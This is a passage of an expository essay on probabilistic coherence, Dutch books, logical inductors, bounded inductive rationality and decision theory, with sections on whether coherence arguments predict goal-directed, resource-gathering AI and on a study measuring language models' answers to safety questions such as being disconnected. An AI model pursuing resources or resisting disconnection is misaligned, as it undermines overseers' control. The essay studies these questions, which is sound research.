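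The probability axioms rule out this kind of ignorance. If A logically implies B, they require B to be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. A coherent agent would have to be certain of every theorem, and a bookie who had proved a theorem the agent hadn't could make a sure profit from the agent.

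### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit the bookie's computing time. Each day the agent lists prices for shares in logical sentences, where a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs as the days pass. The bookie is a trader, a program that uses the prices through day n to determine what to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices.

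Here, a trader "exploits" the prices if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, when its cash and shares are valued on every day in every plausible world. A plausible world on a given day is any way of labelling the sentences true or false that propositional logic does not rule out, given the theorems published by that day.

Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, each new share brings a guaranteed gain of $0.50, so the total gain grows without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30 cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

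This test is much weaker than the Dutch book test because it rules out only losses that an efficient trader can keep inflicting forever. An agent could price a sentence and its negation at $0.75 each for a hundred days, lose a guaranteed $50 to someone who sold it one share of each every day, and still be a logical inductor if its prices improved later.

It still implies that prices settle down, because if a price kept moving from below $0.40 to above $0.60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high without end. These limiting prices obey the probability axioms. An inductor can also price statements accurately before the theorem prover proves them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though there is no general proof of this, and takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. The inductor's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, long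 before anyone could finish running the program on those inputs. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price on day n of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches $0.10.

These guarantees concern only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give the time it takes for the price of a provable sentence to come close to $1, because such a function would let us decide which sentences are provable. A survey of research directions, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

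### How budgeted traders set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that meets the criterion by simulating traders. Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − p shares of a sentence at price p and another buys 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.6, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so their orders cancel and 0.6 is the market price. If the first trader's orders counted three times as much, the price would be 0.7. With traders this simple, the market price is a linear pool (a weighted average) of the prices at which each trader would neither buy nor sell.

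For more complicated traders, the algorithm relies on a requirement that their orders change continuously with the prices. If a rule raises the price of whatever the traders as a whole want to buy and lowers the price of whatever they want to sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders as a whole buy only what costs $1 and sell only what costs nothing, so they cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the combined traders gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all time.

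There are infinitely many traders, and many trade badly, so the algorithm combines them as follows.

1. It lists every efficiently computable trader and lets trader k start on day k.
2. For each whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars, and scales down the copy's orders so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible world.
3. It multiplies each copy's orders by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ and adds all the orders together.

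No trader on the list can exploit the prices. If one could, the combined orders would also gain without limit, because they include a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. But the prices keep the combination's gains below $1.

These traders are subagents only in a loose sense, because a trader needs no beliefs or preferences of its own. For example, it may buy φ and sell "not not φ" whenever φ is cheaper, without any view on whether φ is true. The list also includes traders that don't try to profit. Traders resemble subagents mainly in that their combined orders determine the agent's credences and that a trader loses influence as it uses up its budget. The criterion restricts only the prices, so a logical inductor need not contain any traders. Still, the algorithm makes the whole agent coherent in the limit even though each trader may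 use only a rule about how two prices should be related, whereas pooling starts from members who each have coherent credences.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

Some of the sentences can be about the inductor's own prices, such as "on day n, the price of φ is between 0.6 and 0.8". If an efficient program can write out a series of such sentences, the inductor's prices approach 1 for the true ones and 0 for the false ones. The inductor may still be wrong when the price in question is very close to either end of the stated range, but the margin within which this can happen shrinks towards zero.

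This margin protects the inductor from paradox. Consider the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.80". If the price is below 0.80, the sentence is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If they could switch from buying to selling at exactly 0.80, no price would balance their orders. Continuous traders cannot react to arbitrarily small price differences, and the price provably approaches 0.80. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent at ten tomorrow. Your credence ends up so close to 80 per cent that you cannot tell which side of it the scanner will show.

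A logical inductor also comes to satisfy a version of Reflection, with its present prices matching its expected future ones. Let φₙ be the sentence it considers on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. Then, as n grows,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0,

where Pₙ is the price on day n and Eₙ is the expected value according to that day's prices. A related theorem says, roughly, that if the inductor supposes that it will later have a credence above p in some sentence, its present credence under that supposition is at least p.

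This trust must have exceptions, such as the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so under that supposition the inductor gives it a credence near 0. But if the inductor supposes only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, its credence is about 0.5. The theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually around p. The inductor can therefore generally trust its later self while expecting that self to be wrong about a paradox. Van Fraassen's original principle has no such exception, which let Christensen bring it into conflict with the probability axioms.

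### From prices to decisions

An obvious way to turn a logical inductor into a decision-maker is to have it take the action with the highest expected utility, given that it takes that action. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that this can fail even in a choice between $5 and $10. If the inductor expects taking the $10 to turn out badly, the agent takes the $5 every time. Bets about what happens when it takes the $10 then never pay out, so no trader can profit by correcting the mistake.

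One response is to separate what the agent thinks *would* happen if it took an action from what it expects *given* that it takes the action. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that if these two expectations differ, a bookie can make a Dutch book against the agent. The post also concedes that agents who rely on the second expectation do silly things in a problem called Troll Bridge.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) judges an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. In each of a series of decision problems, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in the paper's sense if it meets two conditions.

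- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure amount x, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises x. The sure amount always pays x, so the agent must estimate at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, so its estimates must eventually be about 0.5 or more too. Since its estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it has to earn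 the larger of x and 0.5, which it can do only by betting when x is below 0.5 and taking the sure amount when x is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner makes the choice, pays what it promised and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 and earns 0.5 therefore loses 0.3 and may be unable to bid as much next time. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so none is permanently excluded. These hypotheses are closer to subagents than the traders are, because each recommends an action and predicts its result. But they all earn the same kind of reward, so they compete to advise on one goal, unlike Alice and Bob, who each want the cake.

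If some option in every round guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently identify that option, then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the guaranteed amount. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. The result holds even when the environment contains a copy of the agent's program and uses the copy to make the other option give no reward whenever the agent picks it.

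That immunity is limited because the agent tries to maximise its reward in the present round and ignores how its choice affects later ones. An exploiter could use attractive early rewards to lead it into problems where every guaranteed reward is low, without violating the theorem. The theory also does not require the agent's estimates to fit together as probabilities do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

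The criterion also does little to determine how several such agents will behave together. Two of them playing a game can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would do better by defecting, whatever the other does.

### An agent who cannot see her own credence

A logical inductor's credences are the prices at which it trades, so it always acts on them. It also learns what they are, within a margin of error that shrinks over time. Zollman and Dorst ask whether a bookie can exploit agents who don't know their own credences at a particular moment.

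An agent has credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will learn this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which violates Reflection because her present credence is 0.5.

We might expect her to reason tomorrow that since she is still unsure, the coin must have landed tails. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents who do not draw this conclusion.

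The non-introspective agent does not know her own credences. After tails, her credence in heads is 0.5, and she knows that if the coin had landed heads, she would be certain of it. She is therefore 50 per cent confident that she is certain of heads. She cannot infer from her uncertainty that the coin landed tails, because she is not sure that she is uncertain.

The unstable agent knows her credences but changes her mind about how she learns. Today she is certain that if the coin lands heads, she will find out. If it lands tails, the next day she sees that her credence in heads is 0.5 and gives probability 0.5 to the coin having landed heads without her noticing, which she had earlier ruled out.

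### Three ways to bet against her

In the first set-up, the agent posts her credences as prices, and the bookie may buy or sell at those prices today and tomorrow. Today he buys a heads ticket from her. Tomorrow he does nothing if her price is 1, and sells her two heads tickets if it is still 0.50.

| Agent's trades | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Today, sells one heads ticket for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
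| Tomorrow, buys two heads tickets for $0.50 each if that is still her price | no trade | −$1.00 |
| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

The bookie does not need to see the coin, because he can infer how it landed from the agent's price. The unstable agent cannot avoid being exploited. The non-introspective agent could notice that she is about to post 0.50, infer that the coin landed tails and change her price to 0. Zollman and Dorst think this is a legitimate defence, because she learns something by looking at her price. But if she revises her credence in this way, she stops violating Reflection as soon as she acts, and if she does not, the bookie can exploit her.

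This set-up may seem unfair to her, since she has to post a price and cannot answer "I don't know". In the second set-up, the bookie proposes each bet and she accepts if her credences give it an expected gain of zero or more. He can base later bets on her earlier answers. For example, he could buy ten heads tickets from her for $5 today and offer to sell one back for $0.99 tomorrow.

If the coin landed heads, she accepts. She then has to pay out $9 on his remaining tickets and loses $4.99 overall. If it landed tails, she refuses, and he offers her twenty heads tickets for $10. That is a fair price by her credences, so she buys the worthless tickets and loses $5. The unstable agent falls for this too. The non-introspective agent can again escape by learning from her own choices. She would refuse the $0.99 ticket only if the coin had landed tails, so after refusing it she should also refuse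 the twenty heads tickets.

In the third set-up, the bookie must decide today which bets to offer on both days, regardless of what the agent posts, accepts or refuses. He can still exploit the unstable agent by using the possibility she rules out today but takes seriously tomorrow.

| Bet | Heads, and she learns it | Heads, and she does not learn it | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
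| Tomorrow | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today she gives the middle column no probability, so the first bet has an expected gain of $0.50. If the coin lands tails, she divides her credence equally between the middle and last columns, and the second bet has an expected gain of $2. If it lands heads and she learns this, the second bet costs her nothing. She accepts both bets and loses at least $1 in every case.

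No fixed set of bets can guarantee a loss for the non-introspective agent. If a bet tomorrow pays her h on heads and t on tails, she accepts it after heads only if h is at least zero, and after tails only if h + t is at least zero. Her payoff if the coin lands heads plus her payoff if it lands tails, counting zero where she refuses, is therefore never negative. The same is true of any bet she accepts today, when heads and tails are equally likely. If she lost money in both cases, the sum over all her bets would be negative, so the bookie cannot guarantee a profit.

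### When acting reveals a credence

The non-introspective agent also has good reason to trust her later credences. Tomorrow she will either know that the coin landed heads or have the same credence as today. Whatever decision she faces, she expects to do at least as well by postponing it, if the delay itself does no harm. Zollman and Dorst call this "valuing" one's future credences. For agents who know their own credences, valuing is equivalent to Reflection, but this agent values her future credences even though they violate Reflection.

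She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the result when the coin lands heads, but this would only throw away information. She could instead raise her present credence in heads to 0.75, to match her expected future credence. But if tails would still leave her credence unchanged, her expected future credence would then rise to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. The two would match only if she were certain of heads before the toss. If she can infer tails from her own uncertainty, that is the best remedy. If she can't, Zollman and Dorst think she may do better to remain vulnerable to a Dutch book than to ignore what she could learn.

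Whether she can use that remedy depends on whether she knows that she reliably acts on her credences. If she does, she can learn about her credences from each act, much as she could from a perfect brain scanner. If she refuses a $0.99 ticket on heads, she learns that she is not certain of heads, which in her situation means the coin landed tails. Zollman and Dorst conclude that such an agent is under strong pressure to satisfy Reflection. An agent can persistently fail to know her credences only if the connection between her credences and actions is somewhat unreliable, or she believes it is.

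They suggest that this unreliability could be random noise. An agent with a credence of 0.6 might act on 0.6 plus a random error, or might imagine a few cases and act on how often the event happens in them. If she takes an even bet, she cannot be sure that her credence is at least 0.5. But the noise also undermines the Dutch book test. An agent with credence 0.75 in both heads and tails might by chance refuse one of the two tickets, so she no longer faces a sure loss even though her credences add up to more than 1.

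One could ignore the noise and ask whether the agent's underlying credences would lead to a sure loss if she acted on them exactly. We would then have to decide what she and the bookie are allowed to learn from her choices. If neither is allowed to learn anything on the second day, only fixed bets remain, and the non-introspective agent counts as coherent. If both are allowed to learn everything, her uncertainty about herself disappears once she takes a revealing bet. Zollman and Dorst do not settle which rule is right, and they admit that the first rule might look cherry-picked.

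Whether a composite agent can find out what it believes depends partly on how its parts are connected. Suppose one component estimates the chance of heads and another trades on the estimate. If the trades follow the estimate exactly and the first component can see them, the system can find out what it believes, and Zollman and Dorst's dilemma applies. If the connection is noisy, or only outsiders can see the trades, the system may remain wrong about its beliefs, and a bookie who can see the trades may learn something from them that the first component cannot.

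## Whether coherent agents are easier to predict or exploit, from 2018

Some AI researchers have used the sure-loss arguments to predict how advanced AI would behave. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system would remove inconsistencies from its preferences because they waste resources. In his example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose spends a lot on taxis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

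In Yudkowsky's version, an agent can lose without a bookie setting out to exploit them. Suppose a trader has eight apples and one orange. She swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Yudkowsky argues that if no consistent set of relative values explains someone's trades, they could have traded differently and ended up with more of some fruit and no less of any other.

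He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he predicts that a very capable system will look coherent to people. If it goes in circles only where avoiding them would be too hard to work out, people will not notice the circles either, so they may as well treat it as having consistent preferences.

### Shah's reply and Grace's answer

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that this tells us nothing about what such a system will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Define

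U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Under this utility function, the system gets the highest possible score at every step, whatever it does. Even a robot that only twitches on the floor maximises it perfectly. So does Mr. S., if we suppose he wanted the exact history in which he pays $75 and ends up with the job he started with. Gustafsson blocks such descriptions by limiting what a rational agent may care about, but the expected-utility axioms contain no such limit. Shah concluded that coherence alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour, such as gathering resources for some lasting purpose. To predict such behaviour, we need a further argument about what people will build.

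Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also points out that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, which may differ from those an observer could invent to make its behaviour look coherent.

In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the program's internal workings favour gym access and money but weigh them differently in each comparison, it has a reason of its own to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence. Once it changes, its behaviour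 will change too.

Grace supports the distinction between behaviour and internal preferences with an example of two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off once its occupants settle their argument. Knowing about the subagents therefore lets us make a prediction that we couldn't make from seeing only the cars.

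She describes three ways incoherence might lead to change. The agent may revise its own preferences, its designers or its training may favour coherent versions, or coherent competitors may displace it. She expects a revised agent to resemble the old one with less internal conflict. If it was indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen, it will more likely come to value the red ball at twelve blue ones than develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less effort and so pursue its aims more forcefully.

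The strength of this pressure is unknown. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she was the primary author, she writes that an agent would reform itself only if it could detect its incoherence, could alter its preferences, faced likely losses large enough to matter, and treated the loss as a reason to change. It could instead reason that each trade was good, so losing the money must be good as well.

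Grace's answer seems right, but it depends on knowing something about what the agent's preferences concern. Shah's point still holds for an observer who knows only that the agent is coherent.

### What an observer can predict

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, says his argument is technically sound but misses a connection between coherence and goals. We can look for this connection by asking how much coherence helps an observer predict what an agent will do.

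Shah's function U does not help at all. To write it down, we must already know what the robot will do in every situation.

Suppose instead we know that an agent choosing among ten cities cares only about which city it ends up in, not how it got there. There are 45 pairs of cities. If the agent has a strict preference within each pair, its choices could form 2⁴⁵ patterns, or about 35 trillion. Only 10!, or about 3.6 million, of these are free of cycles, so coherence rules out all but roughly one pattern in ten million. If we see the agent choose between each city and the next one down in its ranking, we can infer the other 36 choices from those nine. Other sets of nine are less useful. For example, if we see it choose Paris over each of the other nine cities, we learn nothing about how it ranks those nine.

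This gain comes from combining coherence with an assumption about what the agent cares about. Knowing the agent's goal adds much more, because we can then predict results. In Yudkowsky's chess example, a weak player can predict that a much stronger opponent will win, but can't predict the opponent's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well.

That prediction also relies on the opponent's skill. A coherent beginner with false beliefs about chess will lose. Coherence ensures that the agent's efforts will not cancel out. In another of Grace's examples, two people who want to go to different places keep taking the wheel from each other, so they do not get anywhere quickly. If we know where a single driver wants to go and that she can drive, we can predict where she will end up without knowing her route. With the two drivers, we would also need to know who will be at the wheel and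 when.

### A repair that creates a cycle

An agent that fixes one preference at a time can make itself easier to exploit, even though one might expect Grace's three mechanisms to make an agent steadily harder to exploit as it becomes more coherent.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and has a preferential gap between A and C. These preferences already break transitivity, since the agent does not rank A at least as high as C. An exploiter could offer to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A at a small price. The agent's preferences require the second and third trades but only permit the first, so it may refuse and keep A. This is a non-forcing money pump. (Whether preferential gaps always leave an agent such an escape is part of a wider dispute about the theorems, which *There are no coherence theorems* surveys.)

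Now suppose the agent compares only A and C, and decides that it prefers C. This removes its only violation of completeness, but its preferences now form the same cycle as those of Mr. S. If it is also willing to pay a little for each improvement, the upfront pump works on it, because it would no longer refuse to swap A for C.

| Preference between A and C | Complete? | Cycle? | Can the exploiter force a loss? |
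|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No | No | No |
| Prefers C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prefers A | Yes | No | No |

The agent could have filled the gap safely by preferring A, but it would have had to check its other preferences to know this. In a composite agent, the subagent that compares A with C may not have access to the comparisons that involve B. With 100 options there are 161,700 groups of three to check, and longer cycles are also possible while some gaps remain. So pressure to fix each visible fault does not guarantee that the agent becomes more coherent overall.

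### Consistent and random errors in language models

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory. He asked four people to list 60 machine learning models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well a single fixed goal would explain their behaviour. None of these people knew his hypothesis. The higher an entity ranked for intelligence, the lower it tended to rank for coherence. This is weak evidence, because there were only eleven raters, and they may have found the aims of the more intelligent entities harder to follow.

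Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested the idea on language models. They gave each model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

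Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model chooses the right one 60 per cent of the time. One measure of error in the study is each reply's squared distance from the right answer, summed over both options. A right reply scores 0 and a wrong one 2, so the average error is 0.80. The squared bias is the score of the model's average reply, which puts 0.6 on the right answer and 0.4 on the wrong one, giving 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The other 0.48, or 60 per cent of the error, is variance.

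For a single question of this kind, the share always equals the model's accuracy, so a model that is right 99 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99. A high figure therefore reflects the kind of errors a model makes, not how many it makes.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. Much stronger models have since overtaken them. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, 500 software problems and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they collected three replies for each of ten different sets of worked examples.

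On all these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the replies to each science question at the median length. The longer replies had clearly higher error-incoherence, even though the two halves were about equally accurate. The result was the same for software problems when they split the attempts by number of actions.

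Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, it fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on general knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not on the hardest of these. Some of the rise may be an arithmetic effect, because larger models are more accurate and error-incoherence, as a share, can grow with accuracy. That cannot explain the result for longer replies, where accuracy hardly changed.

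In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. They infer that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

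They expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will often serve no stable goal. But their main tasks had clear right answers. They worry that if developers train a system on the wrong objective, most of its error would become consistent as it improves.

Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence in the Dutch book sense. A model that always assigns a credence of 0.75 to heads and 0.75 to tails shows no variance, but a bookie can exploit it. An agent's choices can also vary a lot while its preferences are coherent, for example if it tosses a coin to choose between two equally good options. The study is therefore better evidence about how predictable the models' failures are than about whether a trader could profit from them.

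### Random inconsistency and standing offers

Hägele and colleagues show one question about disconnection on which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample. They chose the question for its high variance. Nobody could reliably predict the model's next answer, so it might seem that nobody could exploit such a system either.

Suppose an agent's credence in an event flips at random between 0.4 and 0.6, with no new evidence. A bookie keeps offering to buy a ticket on the event for 0.45 and to sell one for 0.55.

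| Agent's credence | What the agent does | Bookie's cash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Sells a ticket for 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | Buys a ticket for 0.55 | +0.55 |
| After one of each | The payoffs of the two tickets cancel | +0.10 |

The bookie gains 0.10 on each matched pair whether or not the event happens, and he does not have to predict any of the agent's answers. Skyrms's bookie needed to know the agent's plan to decide whether to buy or sell today, but a bookie with two standing offers can let the agent decide.

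He can also limit his risk to one unmatched ticket at a time. After the first trade, he withdraws the offer the agent accepted and waits for it to accept the other. If the two credences are equally likely each time, completing a pair takes three approaches on average. The agent could stay at 0.6 for a long time by chance, so he cannot say when he will profit, but the chance that he still hasn't completed a pair shrinks towards zero as he keeps trying. Researchers have since measured how much a trader could make from inconsistent prices in language models.

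Zollman and Dorst's noisy agent might by chance refuse one of two overpriced tickets, but this protects it only from a bookie who gets a single try. A trader who can wait will eventually find the agent willing to buy each ticket.

Averaging an agent's answers can make it harder to exploit. Hägele and colleagues took 320 replies from o4-mini to each science question and found that averaging E replies divided the variance by about E but left the bias unchanged. If our agent averaged 16 independent draws of its credence before trading, the average would fall below 0.45 or rise above 0.55 only about 2 per cent of the time. Two subagents with fixed credences of 0.4 and 0.6 can do even better, since they always refuse both offers if they trade from a pooled price of 0.5. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is harder for a system that acts in the world, because it often cannot undo an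 action and try again.

### Coherent agents can be predictable

Coherence fixes the agent's prices, which protects it from standing offers but does not stop an opponent from predicting its choices. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins $1 from the second if the coins match and loses $1 to the second otherwise.

Suppose the first player is a coherent agent that thinks its opponent is equally likely to show heads or tails. Each choice has an expected gain of zero, so the agent may choose either, and it always breaks such ties by showing heads. An opponent who knows this shows tails and wins every time. The agent can learn from its losses and switch, but an opponent with a copy of its program can predict the switch. If the opponent predicts correctly with probability q, the agent loses an average of 2q − 1 dollars per round, or $0.50 when q is 0.75.

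The agent could avoid any expected loss by tossing a fair coin that the opponent cannot predict. Expected utility theory allows this but does not require it, since a random choice between two options is never worth more than the better one. Randomness helps here by hiding which of two equally valued options the agent will choose, whereas in the standing-offers case it changed the price the agent put on the same ticket.

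None of this is a Dutch book, because the opponent uses information about the agent's next move that the agent may lack, and the agent sometimes wins unless the predictions are perfect. An agent that knows how good its opponent's predictions are can also decline to play, if the rules allow it. But some coherent agents accept a losing game even when they know all this.

### The boxes that a causal decision theorist buys

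Causal and evidential decision theory are two versions of expected utility theory that differ over whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about things it cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the $1,000,000.

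Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) turns this disagreement into a way to make money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both know her predictions are right with probability 0.75.

Whichever box he buys contains the $3 only if she was wrong, so her expected gain is $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory makes the same calculation and declines to buy.

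Under causal decision theory, he should buy a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. Once he has bought it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

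This is only an expected loss. The buyer gains $2 a quarter of the time and loses $1 otherwise. If he faced 100 independent offers, he would lose $25 on average but have about a 3 per cent chance of finishing ahead. A causal theorist can also dispute the expectation itself, because the two theories disagree about how to calculate it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after predicting what the buyer will do on Tuesday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She does not need to predict his response to this offer. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and on Monday he evaluates that purchase as he would anyone else's, so he expects it to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

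This resembles the upfront pump, in which Mr. S. pays to avoid what he will choose later. But Mr. S. had cyclic preferences, whereas the buyer's preferences at any one time can obey all the expected-utility axioms. The buyer loses because he evaluates Tuesday's choice differently when Tuesday comes. The seller does not need secret information either, since a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without the seller ever looking inside.

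Any accuracy above one half is enough for the seller if she adjusts the prize, which answers a defender of causal theory who might say that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. With an accuracy of 0.51 and a prize of $2.02, the buyer expects to gain at least a cent from one of the boxes, and the seller expects to gain about a cent from whichever he buys. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller knows its code, she can predict it perfectly.

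The buyer could toss a coin to decide which box to buy. If the seller cannot predict the toss, the buyer makes money on average. But under causal decision theory, at least one box is always at least as good as the toss, so the theory does not require him to use this defence. The seller can also announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause him a loss, so he chooses a box without doing so.

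Others might accept the result but deny that it is a fault. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist would pay to commit to taking one box before the prediction is made, but would take both afterwards. Defenders explain that the theorist changes course because they can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. This seems a good reply to that defence, though a causal theorist can still say that the questions on the two days differ, because Monday's is about a future choice and Tuesday's is about a present one.

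One could instead revise the theory so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday. Like a resolute Mr. S., he then refuses to pay the $0.20. But this does not help him in the original one-day problem, where he has no earlier plan to follow. It is also unclear what to do if the buyer's wife decides on Monday, using the same beliefs and decision theory and their joint bank account. If both follow ordinary causal theory, she pays the $0.20 to keep him away from the boxes. Two subagents that act on different days for the same owner could lose money in the same way.

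Another revision drops the assumption that the buyer has a single credence about each box. He could consider several probability distributions, including one in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second is probably empty. He would then judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Under this rule he would buy neither box, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent without precise credences is not coherent in the standard sense, but it avoids a loss that a coherent causal theorist accepts.

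## Committees of subagents with veto power, from 2019

An agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid trading in circles if it never trades between two options that its preferences don't rank. In "Why Subagents?" (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that such an agent behaves like a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences of its own and a veto over every trade.

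In Wentworth's pizza example, an agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It will not swap pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or the reverse, even if the offer includes an extra penny.

No utility function over toppings describes this agent, because it won't trade mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom, even for an extra penny. If one topping had higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it, and if their utilities were equal, it would accept either trade for a penny. Yet the agent never pays to end up where it started, because every swap it accepts adds a topping.

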